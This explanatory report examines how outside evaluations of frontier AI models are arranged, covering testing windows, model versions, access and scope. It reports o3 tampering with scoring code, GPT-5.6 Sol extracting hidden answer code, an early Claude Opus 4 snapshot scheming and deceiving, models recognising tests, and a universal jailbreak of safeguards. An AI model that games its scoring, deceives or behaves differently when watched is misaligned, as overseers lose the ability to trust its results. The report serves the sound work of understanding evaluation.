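# Testing time, model versions, access and scope in AI evaluations arranged by developers

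## How an outside evaluation of an AI model is arranged

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do or how it behaves. The companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run many evaluations themselves. They also invite outside organisations to run some, usually shortly before a new model comes out. A summary of the outside tests often appears in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. On release day, these summaries may be the public's only independent evidence about the model. But the developer usually decides how long the outside testers have, which version of the model they receive, what they may do with it and which risks they may study.

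*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. An audit, as the paper defines it, goes further, because a qualified party examines a company's records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. The paper judged at the start of 2026 that frontier AI auditing in this full sense did not yet exist, and that there was only a patchwork of privately negotiated tests.

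### What evaluators test for

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, they typically cover a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, automate cyberattacks, and do AI research autonomously. A tester might place the model in a simulated company network and record how far it breaks in.

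Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The usual example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in tests for deception, asks more narrowly whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. Propensity differs from capability, since a model may be quite able to deceive its developers and never do it.

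Safeguard evaluations measure how well the protections around a model, such as filters, monitors and blocking systems, hold up when testers attack them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in this way. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that produced forbidden answers across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied.

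The kind of test determines which model the tester needs. Someone measuring capability needs a model that does not refuse, because a refusal does not show whether the model could have done the task. Developers can supply a helpful-only model for this purpose, a version that answers any request, even a harmful one. Someone testing safeguards needs the model with every protection it will have when the public uses it.

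### Why the same model can score high or low

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training. For example, a model that fails to repair a faulty program in one try may succeed if it can run the program, read the error message and try again ten times. The software that supplies the tools and lets the model work in steps is called the scaffold, or "harness" in OpenAI's usage.

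OpenAI reports that in a UK AISI test on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million. A model may therefore fail a test because it is weak or because the test didn't bring out its full ability. If its score is still rising when the budget runs out, that score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

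Scores can also come out too high. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates how well models work on their own, first estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at roughly 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers discounted successes the model achieved by exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

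Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may change the model's behaviour. Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where the model understood that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, showed clear signs of awareness in 52% of the samples, against none in a comparison condition. Testers could not have seen these signs from the answers alone.

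Results also depend on which copy of the model the testers have. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. The release candidate is the checkpoint that the developer intends to release unless testing gives it a reason not to. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

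### What counts as a commissioned evaluation

A commissioned evaluation is a test of a model by an outside organisation, the external evaluator, at the developer's invitation and on agreed terms, with or without payment. The definition excludes in-house testing, which the developer's own staff do, and independent research on a released model, which requires no invitation. METR has done both commissioned evaluations and independent research. It labels its reports on GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 "Partnership" and those on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 "No company involvement". Independent researchers avoid the conditions a developer might set for early access, but they can't start testing until the model is public.

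Testing required by law is a separate case because the developer cannot decline it. A test is not compulsory just because a government body runs it. Christina Knight, speaking on Lawfare, a publication on law and security, described an AI safety institute as a government-backed scientific office that is not necessarily a regulator. By OpenAI's account, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked as the company's partner when it looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent in 2025. Such a test is a commissioned evaluation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) still described safety testing as depending on companies' voluntary cooperation, although the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to outside evaluation where they can find qualified testers.

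### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people at most work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier models, with 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Among the private evaluators, SecureBio covers biological risk, Irregular covers cyberattack, and Transluce favours methods that look inside the model. Commercial firms have begun to join them. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and SecureBio, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

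METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It is funded by donations, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. According to its donation page, it also declines gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept access and tokens from developers, meaning free use of their models. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, noted in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several developers provide this for research even when METR is not evaluating anything for them.

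Unpaid evaluations still count as commissioned because the evaluator depends on the developer for access to the model, which only the developer can provide before release. Brundage and colleagues point out that access to the next model depends on staying on cooperative terms with the developer.

OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), though some decline. It may pay them directly, subsidize the cost of running the models, or do both, and it states that no payment depends on the results. That rule removes the most obvious incentive to report good results, but it doesn't affect whether a critical evaluator is invited back. Anthropic adds the condition that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

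### What OpenAI asks outsiders to do

"External testing" in a system card can mean different kinds of work. OpenAI describes three, including independent evaluation, in which an outside team uses its own methods to assess a particular capability or risk. For GPT-5, the subjects included long autonomous work, scheming, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking.

In a methodology review, outside assessors examine the developer's tests without repeating them. OpenAI chose this arrangement for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and train further. It wanted to know whether a malicious actor could make the model dangerous in biology or cybersecurity by training it further. Few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it itself and spent several weeks sharing methods and results with the assessors. It adopted some of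 their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

OpenAI also uses what it calls subject-matter expert probing. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts tried their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

Of these, only the independent evaluation can provide new data from an outsider's own tests to compare with the developer's results. Methodology reviewers can show that an argument is weak, but they work from material the developer supplies. The expert panel's scores go into OpenAI's own assessment. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes outside work that checks a developer's safety claims from work that mainly gives the developer expertise or extra labor.

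### From invitation to publication

An engagement starts with an invitation from the developer, who decides whom to ask and when. OpenAI has also invited researchers to apply, in *Early access for safety testing*. Evaluators can refuse, and they have so few staff that they have to choose which invitations to accept. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators weigh the model's expected risk and how much they would learn from the exercise.

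The developer and the assessor then negotiate a contract privately, with the developer in the stronger position. Outsiders rarely see the terms, though OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. In the excerpts, confidential information includes unreleased models and their outputs, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

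Developers and evaluators share the choice of questions more evenly. In an independent evaluation, the developer typically chooses the risk area and the evaluator chooses the tests within it. OpenAI keeps more control over red teaming, in which people probe a model for faults and weak safeguards. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, it lists the scope, the selection of testers, the models they may use and the format of their final reports as parts of campaign design. OpenAI has since published its priorities for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports four areas, including the company's safeguards and its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it adequately manages an activity's risks.

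The developer then delivers the model, normally through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send it requests on the developer's servers. The developer picks the checkpoint and the level of access. By default, OpenAI provides models and information meant for the public, and it gives deeper access when an evaluation requires it. The Frontier Model Forum advises giving assessors only the information necessary. Until recently, evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). In November 2026, OpenAI announced a different arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with outside staff carrying out assessments while working inside the company.

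The evaluator controls the testing, within limits the developer has already set. Even so, the developer's systems can disrupt the work without anyone intending it. Brundage and colleagues list very low rate limits, API faults that appear only after hours of testing, and model updates partway through that invalidate earlier results.

The developer reads an evaluator's draft before it is published. OpenAI says that it reviews and approves publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, grounds that would not cover rejecting a paper merely because the company dislikes its conclusions. The contract excerpt is broader. It requires written approval before any publication and does not list permitted reasons for withholding approval. The definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots" that the public does not have on the proposed publication date, so findings about an early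 checkpoint that never ships can stay confidential after the finished model is on sale, unless OpenAI permits disclosure. Constantin reported that, under the principles OpenAI published in September 2026, developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

The developer can summarise an outside evaluation in its system card, where it controls the wording. The evaluator can publish a separate report, as METR and Irregular did on GPT-5 and Apollo Research did on OpenAI's o1. Sometimes both are published. Someone who reads only the system card may learn little, because Brundage and colleagues found cards that mention outside testers without naming them or explaining their methods.

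### The four terms

Four terms of such an agreement most limit what an evaluator can find. The testing window is the time the evaluator has to use the model before a release or reporting deadline. The version is the checkpoint the evaluator receives, which may differ from the model the public gets. Affordances are what the evaluator may do with the model and know about it, such as reading its chain of thought or training it further. Scope is the risks, questions, models and stages of development that the evaluation may cover.

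## How long evaluators get and what the time buys

The testing window opens when the developer delivers a working copy of the model. Developers and evaluators usually state the window's length in days, but evaluators can do very different amounts of testing in two windows of the same length.

Calendar days include weekends but business days don't, so ten business days last about two weeks. Staff hours measure human work. Two people working eight hours a day for ten business days put in 160 hours, and ten people put in 800. A run is one attempt by the model at one task, and computers can carry out runs overnight without staff present. Usable days are those left after setup, outages and report writing. If an evaluator has ten business days, spends two connecting its software to the developer's servers, loses one to an API fault and keeps the last two for writing, it has five days to test the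 model.

Testing can't start until training has produced a checkpoint worth testing, and it usually has to end by the model's release date, or a little earlier if the findings must go into the system card, which is published with the model. If training runs late and the release date holds, the evaluator gets less time. Editing also takes some of that time. In METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), METR drafted a summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR signed off on the final text for the system card.

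### The o3 and o4-mini evaluation

OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, and METR published its results the same day. According to OpenAI's system card, METR tested earlier checkpoints of both models over 15 days. OpenAI also shared some of its internal test results and helped METR interpret its own. METR estimated time horizons, at 50% reliability, of about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. Both exceeded the time horizons of other public models and METR's projections from earlier trends.

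METR called the evaluation preliminary. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had done the work in a relatively short time and had tried the models only with simple scaffolds. It expected more elicitation to raise the scores. METR also said that testing capabilities before deployment was not enough by itself to manage risk.

Even in that time, METR caught o3 reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing the task. METR detected attempts in roughly 1% of runs, but the rate varied a lot from task to task. In 5 of 24 runs of a task to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring function, for example by altering the timing code so that it recorded almost no running time. METR gave successful hacks a score of zero.

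The shortage of time could have distorted the estimate in either direction. Simple scaffolds probably made o3 look weaker than it was, and any cheating that METR missed made it look stronger, but the size of each error is unknown.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) illustrates how easily reviewers can miss cheating. METR checked for unusually high scores and also used a language model to monitor the runs. Both methods found the same two cases, the monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found a fifth. METR concluded that its count might be a significant underestimate. It described the monitor as crude, said it had done very little work on the monitor's instructions, and thought a much more accurate monitor was feasible, so more staff hours would probably have uncovered more cases.

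OpenAI's summary in the system card mentions the 15 days but leaves out METR's remarks about the short time and the simple scaffolds. It does include the broader point that testing a fully trained model lets outsiders give only limited safety assurances. OpenAI publicly disputed that it was compromising on safety.

### The Financial Times report

Five days before the release, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was cutting the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently received just days for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relays the newspaper's report that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and now sometimes get less than a week. "It's reckless",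 one current tester said. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had only days to evaluate o3 and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

METR's 15 days are consistent with the Financial Times account, which covered OpenAI's own staff as well as outside groups, and different groups may have had different amounts of time. METR also worked on earlier checkpoints, so we can't tell from the 15 days how long anyone had with the finished model.

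The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, because a few people testing for six months could spend fewer staff hours than a large team testing for two weeks. But going from six months to one week cuts testing time about 26-fold. The newspaper's sources also described fewer resources and less thorough tests, so larger teams are unlikely to have made up the difference.

### Windows for other models

Evaluators and developers have published the length of the testing window for only some models. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before its release. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of API access with visible reasoning to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026). METR had the same number of days for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

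| Model | Date | Evaluator | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | About a week |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | Ten business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | Ten business days |

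The two windows from 2026 are longer than the shortest ones from 2025 and about as long as METR's window for o3. They are half as long as the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice mentions. Since both involve the same developer and the same evaluator, they are weak evidence that windows have lengthened in general. METR's reports on Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from June 2026, don't give the length of the window.

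Ten business days allowed a modest amount of testing. METR gave Claude Opus 5.5 five tasks. It ran a few evaluations on Claude Mythos 5.1 to complement information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR was also working on several models at once. It published its Mythos 5.1 results on 1 September and its Opus 5.5 results on 22 September, and the observations in METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) date from 23 September. The number of business days doesn't show how METR divided its staff among the models.

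The Mythos 5.2 case also shows that a report's publication date is a poor guide to how long testing lasted. METR published those observations on 9 November, nearly seven weeks after it made them, so counting the time up to publication could overstate the testing period by weeks.

### What takes the time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work behind one of its standard measurements. With an unreleased model, staff first set up access controls and sort out unfamiliar behaviour in the API. They then test the model on a few practice tasks, choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. For instance, if a scaffold garbles a tool's output, the model may fail a task it could easily have done.

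METR then starts the main test, with six runs of each task and about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these take about a day, but the software often breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and METR has to repair it and run it again. Staff also check whether the model had a large enough token budget. Programs and people flag runs that look like cheating, and several reviewers read the flagged runs and settle the scores. METR then analyzes the results. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

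A week with GPT-4.5 was therefore at the bottom of METR's range for a single measurement. Ten business days are at the top and leave little room for a second scaffold, a new kind of test or anything unexpected. The runs take up perhaps a tenth of that time, so faster computers would not shorten the process much, but more reviewers or more robust tasks might.

Cheating has made the review harder. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways from the same data:

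| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It also believed that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats. With more time, testers could have reworded the tasks, closed the loopholes and run everything again, which would probably have helped more than extra runs on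 the faulty versions.

### Designing harder tests

Building new tests takes longer than anything else on this list. METR's measurement depends on knowing how long each task takes a person, so METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages their successful times. A 40-hour task takes one person a full working week, half of a ten-business-day window, and produces a single timing if the person succeeds. METR still has to check that the task works and that the scoring can't be fooled.

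Models have quickly outgrown existing tests. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explained that the newer model could already do nearly everything in the test suite. Few tasks were long enough to separate a strong model from a very strong one, and METR had often guessed how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it.

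METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite's measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. A longer testing window would not have fixed this, because a model gets the same high score each time it repeats tasks it can already do.

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026) ran into this limit. METR wanted to quickly find a level of ability it could be confident the model did not exceed. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. METR could not set an upper bound, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still thought the model was probably unable to reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR said a more confident assessment would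 require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

### What a number of runs can rule out

Some dangerous behaviour may be rare, and the number of runs limits how rare a behaviour the testers can expect to see. Suppose a model sabotages its work once in 1,000 runs on average. The chance that any one run is free of sabotage is 0.999. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next, the chance that *n* runs are all free of it is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing sabotage at least once is therefore

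1 − 0.999^*n*

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 runs on average, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 26% in 300 independent runs, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. A team with time for only 300 runs would probably miss it. To have the same chance of seeing a behaviour ten times rarer, the team would need about ten times as many runs.

The same reasoning gives a limit on how common a behaviour can be when nobody has seen it. Suppose *n* runs show no failure. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which a spotless record of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

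(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. With 3,000, the bound falls to 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in every million uses.

In METR's tests, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of the graphics-chip task, or about 21%. If that was the true rate, METR's standard six runs would have had a 25% chance of showing no tampering. If o3 had instead tampered in 1% of runs on every task, 24 runs of this one would have had only a 21% chance of catching it. METR's findings therefore depended as much on its choice of tasks as on the number of runs.

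These formulas assume independent runs, but runs of the same task usually aren't independent. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. The evaluator learns little more from six runs of such a task than from one. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 1,000 runs at six per task and a correlation of 0.5, the evaluator has the equivalent of about 286 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

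Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem because it can affect every run. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 30,000 runs would give a precise estimate of how it behaves when it knows it is being tested, which may differ from how it behaves in use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation, so the problem is hard to dismiss for recent models.

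The formulas also assume that testers notice every failure. If reviewers catch only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*. A day spent improving the review can therefore be worth as much as a day spent doubling the number of runs.

### Whether more time finds more

The best evidence on the effect of testing time would come from giving two similar teams the same model for different lengths of time. None of the cases above includes such a comparison. METR has said that it needed more time, but it has an interest in longer testing windows. It also says when time is not the main obstacle, as it did when it lacked enough hard tasks.

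The effort needed to break safeguards gives a more direct measure. UK AISI reported in late 2025 that its experts had needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Both searches fit into even a short testing window, but the second took about forty times as long. Another fortyfold increase would bring the search to around 280 hours, which four people could complete in ten business days but one person could not. On this kind of work, staff hours limit what evaluators find at least as much as the calendar does. A team that stopped after 80 hours would then report that it had found no universal jailbreak, even though it might have found one in the same model after 300.

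The tests themselves now often limit what capability evaluations can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements on the kinds of work AI research involves, and concludes that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives some of the results, drawing on MIT Technology Review. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with open-ended tasks that require judgment. Models did worse than people on one of the open-ended tasks, which was to score philosophical arguments.

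Open-ended tasks take up staff hours that the older ones do not. A computer can check a model's repair of a program in seconds, but an expert has to read and judge a research direction it proposes, and another expert may disagree. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. If he is right, an evaluator can't make up for a short testing period by running more copies of the test, because the same few experts would have to read the extra results.

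The main argument against treating the number of days as decisive is that testing can be automated. Software can run hundreds of tasks in parallel, and METR already uses language models to help flag suspicious runs. If 1,000 runs take a day and the runs are independent, a well-prepared evaluator could collect 3,000 in three days and reach a bound of 0.1%. Evaluators may well get more evidence from a week in 2026 than they did from a month in 2023. This argument is strong for existing tests that a computer can score.

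AI models are less useful for designing new tests. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Newer models are better at this. METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". If this continues, AI systems may soon do some of the design work that now takes METR's researchers weeks, but evaluators would then have to check tests written by the same kind of system they are testing.

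Evaluators can also do much of this work before a window opens. Kinniment and colleagues used public models, so no developer's release date limited how long they could spend building and checking their tasks. An evaluator that arrives with finished tests can spend most of its ten days running them and reading the results. An unreleased model may still find loopholes that no earlier model found, and the evaluator has to fix those while the window is open.

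## Which version of the model is tested

A developer can give evaluators more time by letting them start before training has finished. The evaluators then test a model that is still changing, and the public may get one that behaves differently.

### Checkpoint, release candidate, released model, deployed system

A model's name can refer to any checkpoint of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the release candidate, the released model or the deployed system. The released model is the copy that customers can use or download. The deployed system, which people use when they open a chat app, is the released model together with its filters, tools and standing instructions.

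A test result that is correct for one version of a model can be misleading for another. Suppose an evaluator tests a checkpoint in March and finds that it gives usable advice on breaking into a company network in 30 of 100 attempts. In April the developer trains the model to refuse such requests, and the release candidate helps in 5. The developer ships that candidate in May behind a filter that blocks 4 of those 5 answers, so the deployed system helps in only 1. In June the developer adds web search, which lets the system look up newly discovered software flaws, and the figure rises to 8.

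The relevant figure depends on the risk. For an ordinary user in May, who faces the filter, it is 1 in 100. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter and can also try to train the refusals away, so even 5 in 100 may be too low.

A model's public name can refer to more than one version. When the US and UK AI safety institutes compared o1 with other models in 2024, they had to label the versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet "old" and "new" because Anthropic had released two under that name, in June and October. Deployed systems also change after release. UK AISI lists changes that may call for new tests, including new tools, training for a specialised field, a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and a service that lets customers train the model further. It adds that third-party research may let users get more out of a model, so a test result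 can go out of date even if the weights stay the same.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. METR said that month that it had tested an earlier checkpoint, not the released o1 or o1-pro. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the full write-up of those tests to 31 January 2025, eight weeks after o1's release.

The two government institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), also tested an early version of o1. They reported that it lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public model and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Their staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. With these changes, o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges when given ten tries at each, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. The institutes thought a version better optimised for tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made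 no claims about other versions.

Those warnings are on the report's first page. On the next page, the institutes say they tested "a version of o1 released on Dec 5, 2024". A reader who skipped the warnings could easily think the 45% was measured on the public model.

### OpenAI's o3

With o3, the version that outsiders tested first was the stronger one. In December 2024 OpenAI invited ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, to share results for a preview of the model. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gave scores for the o3 that the public received:

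| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | Low compute | 76% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | High compute | 88% |
| Public o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning | 41% |
| Public o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning | 53% |

The two models' settings don't correspond, so the comparison is less precise than the table makes it look. At medium reasoning the public model returned answers to only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still well below the preview's lower figure. At high reasoning the model returned only 37 answers, too few for a usable score to compare with the preview's 88%, which would have been the most useful comparison.

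OpenAI told ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the preview, could take in images, and had been tuned for chat and other products. It also couldn't use as much computing power per answer. OpenAI said it had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training but had not trained the public model on it directly. Because all of this changed at once, the scores can't show how much of the drop came from reduced computing power and how much from different training.

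An early checkpoint can score higher than a later version of the model, as o3-preview did, so its result is not always a minimum. Evaluators sometimes treat it as one because they expect more training to make a model more capable. That may have been right for o1, whose early version had faults that OpenAI could repair.

Strictly speaking, METR's o3 results are also estimates for the earlier checkpoints it tested. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors had both early checkpoints and launch candidates. This is compatible with METR having tested only earlier checkpoints, because the statement covers the assessors as a group. It doesn't show that any assessor ran the same test on both. To show that, OpenAI would have to say which checkpoint produced each result.

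### Claude Opus 4

A warning about one version of a model may not apply to a later one. Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, publicly or internally. Anthropic disclosed the advice in its May 2025 system card and said that later training had changed the model.

Both could be right, since Apollo's advice concerned the snapshot and Anthropic's answer concerned the finished model. Running the finished model through the same scenarios would check Anthropic's answer. Even a good result would call for some caution if the developer had trained the model on similar situations, because the model might have learned to behave well in them while keeping the underlying tendency.

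The episode is still a good argument for early testing. If an evaluator first sees a model in the week before its release and reports a problem, the developer has little time to retrain the model. It is also much easier for a company to accept advice against releasing a version it never planned to sell.

### Early access or late access

Suppose training ends on the 20th of the month and the developer releases the model on the 30th. An evaluator who waits for the finished model has ten days to test it. One who starts on the 1st has thirty days, but spends the first twenty testing versions that the developer will replace.

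Longer access to the finished model would solve this, but tests of a final or near-final checkpoint delay the release for as long as they last, as Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) points out. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time, because staff have to oversee them. A developer could freeze the release candidate while outsiders test it, and a fixed waiting period would require it to, but it could not sell the model during that time.

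Evaluators can get some of the benefit of both by dividing the work. Setup and repairs take up much of a testing window, so an evaluator could do them on an early checkpoint and save the release candidate for the runs and the review. In the example above, that would leave most of the last ten days for testing the release candidate.

This works only if the two versions are similar enough for the preparation to carry over. The institutes that tested o1 designed their fixes for one early version's trouble with tools. A later version without that trouble might not need the fixes, or might do better with a different scaffold. If the developer changes the model again after the final runs, the evaluator has again tested a version that won't be released.

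### Carrying a result from one version to another

The most direct way to find out whether an early result still holds is to rerun some of the tests on the new version. How much this can show depends on the number of runs. Suppose a model misbehaved in 10% of runs as an early checkpoint and misbehaves in 20% after further training. If the evaluator does *n* independent runs of each version, the standard error of the measured difference (its typical error from chance alone) is

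√(0.1 × 0.9/*n* + 0.2 × 0.8/*n*)

With 50 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors, here 14 points, before they rule out chance. If the true rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the evaluator would fail to detect the change about 70% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 200 runs of each version. A quick rerun on the last afternoon can therefore catch a drastic change, but a rerun that shows no significant difference is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

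A rerun also detects only changes that the selected tests can measure. A task that both versions pass every time can't show that the newer one is more capable, and a rerun of the hacking tests won't reveal any new biology skill the model gained from the extra training.

To choose the right tests, the evaluator needs a description of what the developer changed. ARC Prize's account of o3 shows how such a description helps and where it falls short. Anyone who read that OpenAI had cut the computing power and removed the puzzles from the training data would have expected a lower score, but couldn't have worked out how much lower. A description fails completely if the developer leaves out an important change or doesn't realise that a change was important.

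Apollo Research proposes a fuller record, which it calls a process review. Each time the developer changes course during training, it writes down what it observed and how it responded. For instance, it might record that the model had begun to exploit a faulty scoring program, and that staff fixed the program and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Or it might record that staff left the program alone and added training data meant to overwrite the habit.

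Such a record would help an outsider interpret a rerun. Suppose an evaluator finds alarming passages in a model's chain of thought and the developer responds by training on more pleasant-looking reasoning. If the passages then disappear, the model may have improved, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down. Apollo warns that each fix may be reasonable alone, but a long series can amount to training the model to look safe. It thinks companies could share a partly redacted log more easily than their training data. It also admits that nobody yet knows how much of this training pressure is acceptable, so an evaluator could read the whole log and still not know how far to discount the result.

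A fingerprint of the weights can show only whether the weights have changed. A cryptographic hash function creates this fingerprint by turning a file of any size into a short code, and changing a single number in the file produces a different code. If the code for the checkpoint that the evaluator tested matches the code for the released model, the weights are the same, and no one has to rerun tests because of further training.

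If the codes differ, the evaluator learns only that something changed. Developers sometimes round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the code just as a month of further training would. A match shows only that the weights are the same. The developer may still have added a filter, connected a new tool or cut the computing power for each answer, and any of these could change the result. An evaluator working through an API doesn't have the weights needed to compute the code, so it has to trust the code the developer reports or rely on secure hardware or a third party to produce it.

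These methods work best together because a matching fingerprint makes a rerun unnecessary only for tests of the model alone. For other tests, the record of changes helps the evaluator decide what to rerun. Charnock and colleagues draw a similar distinction, suggesting that basic access may be enough for a minor update but that a large jump in capability calls for much more access. A developer that calls an update minor should have to explain why, since small changes in training can have unexpected effects.

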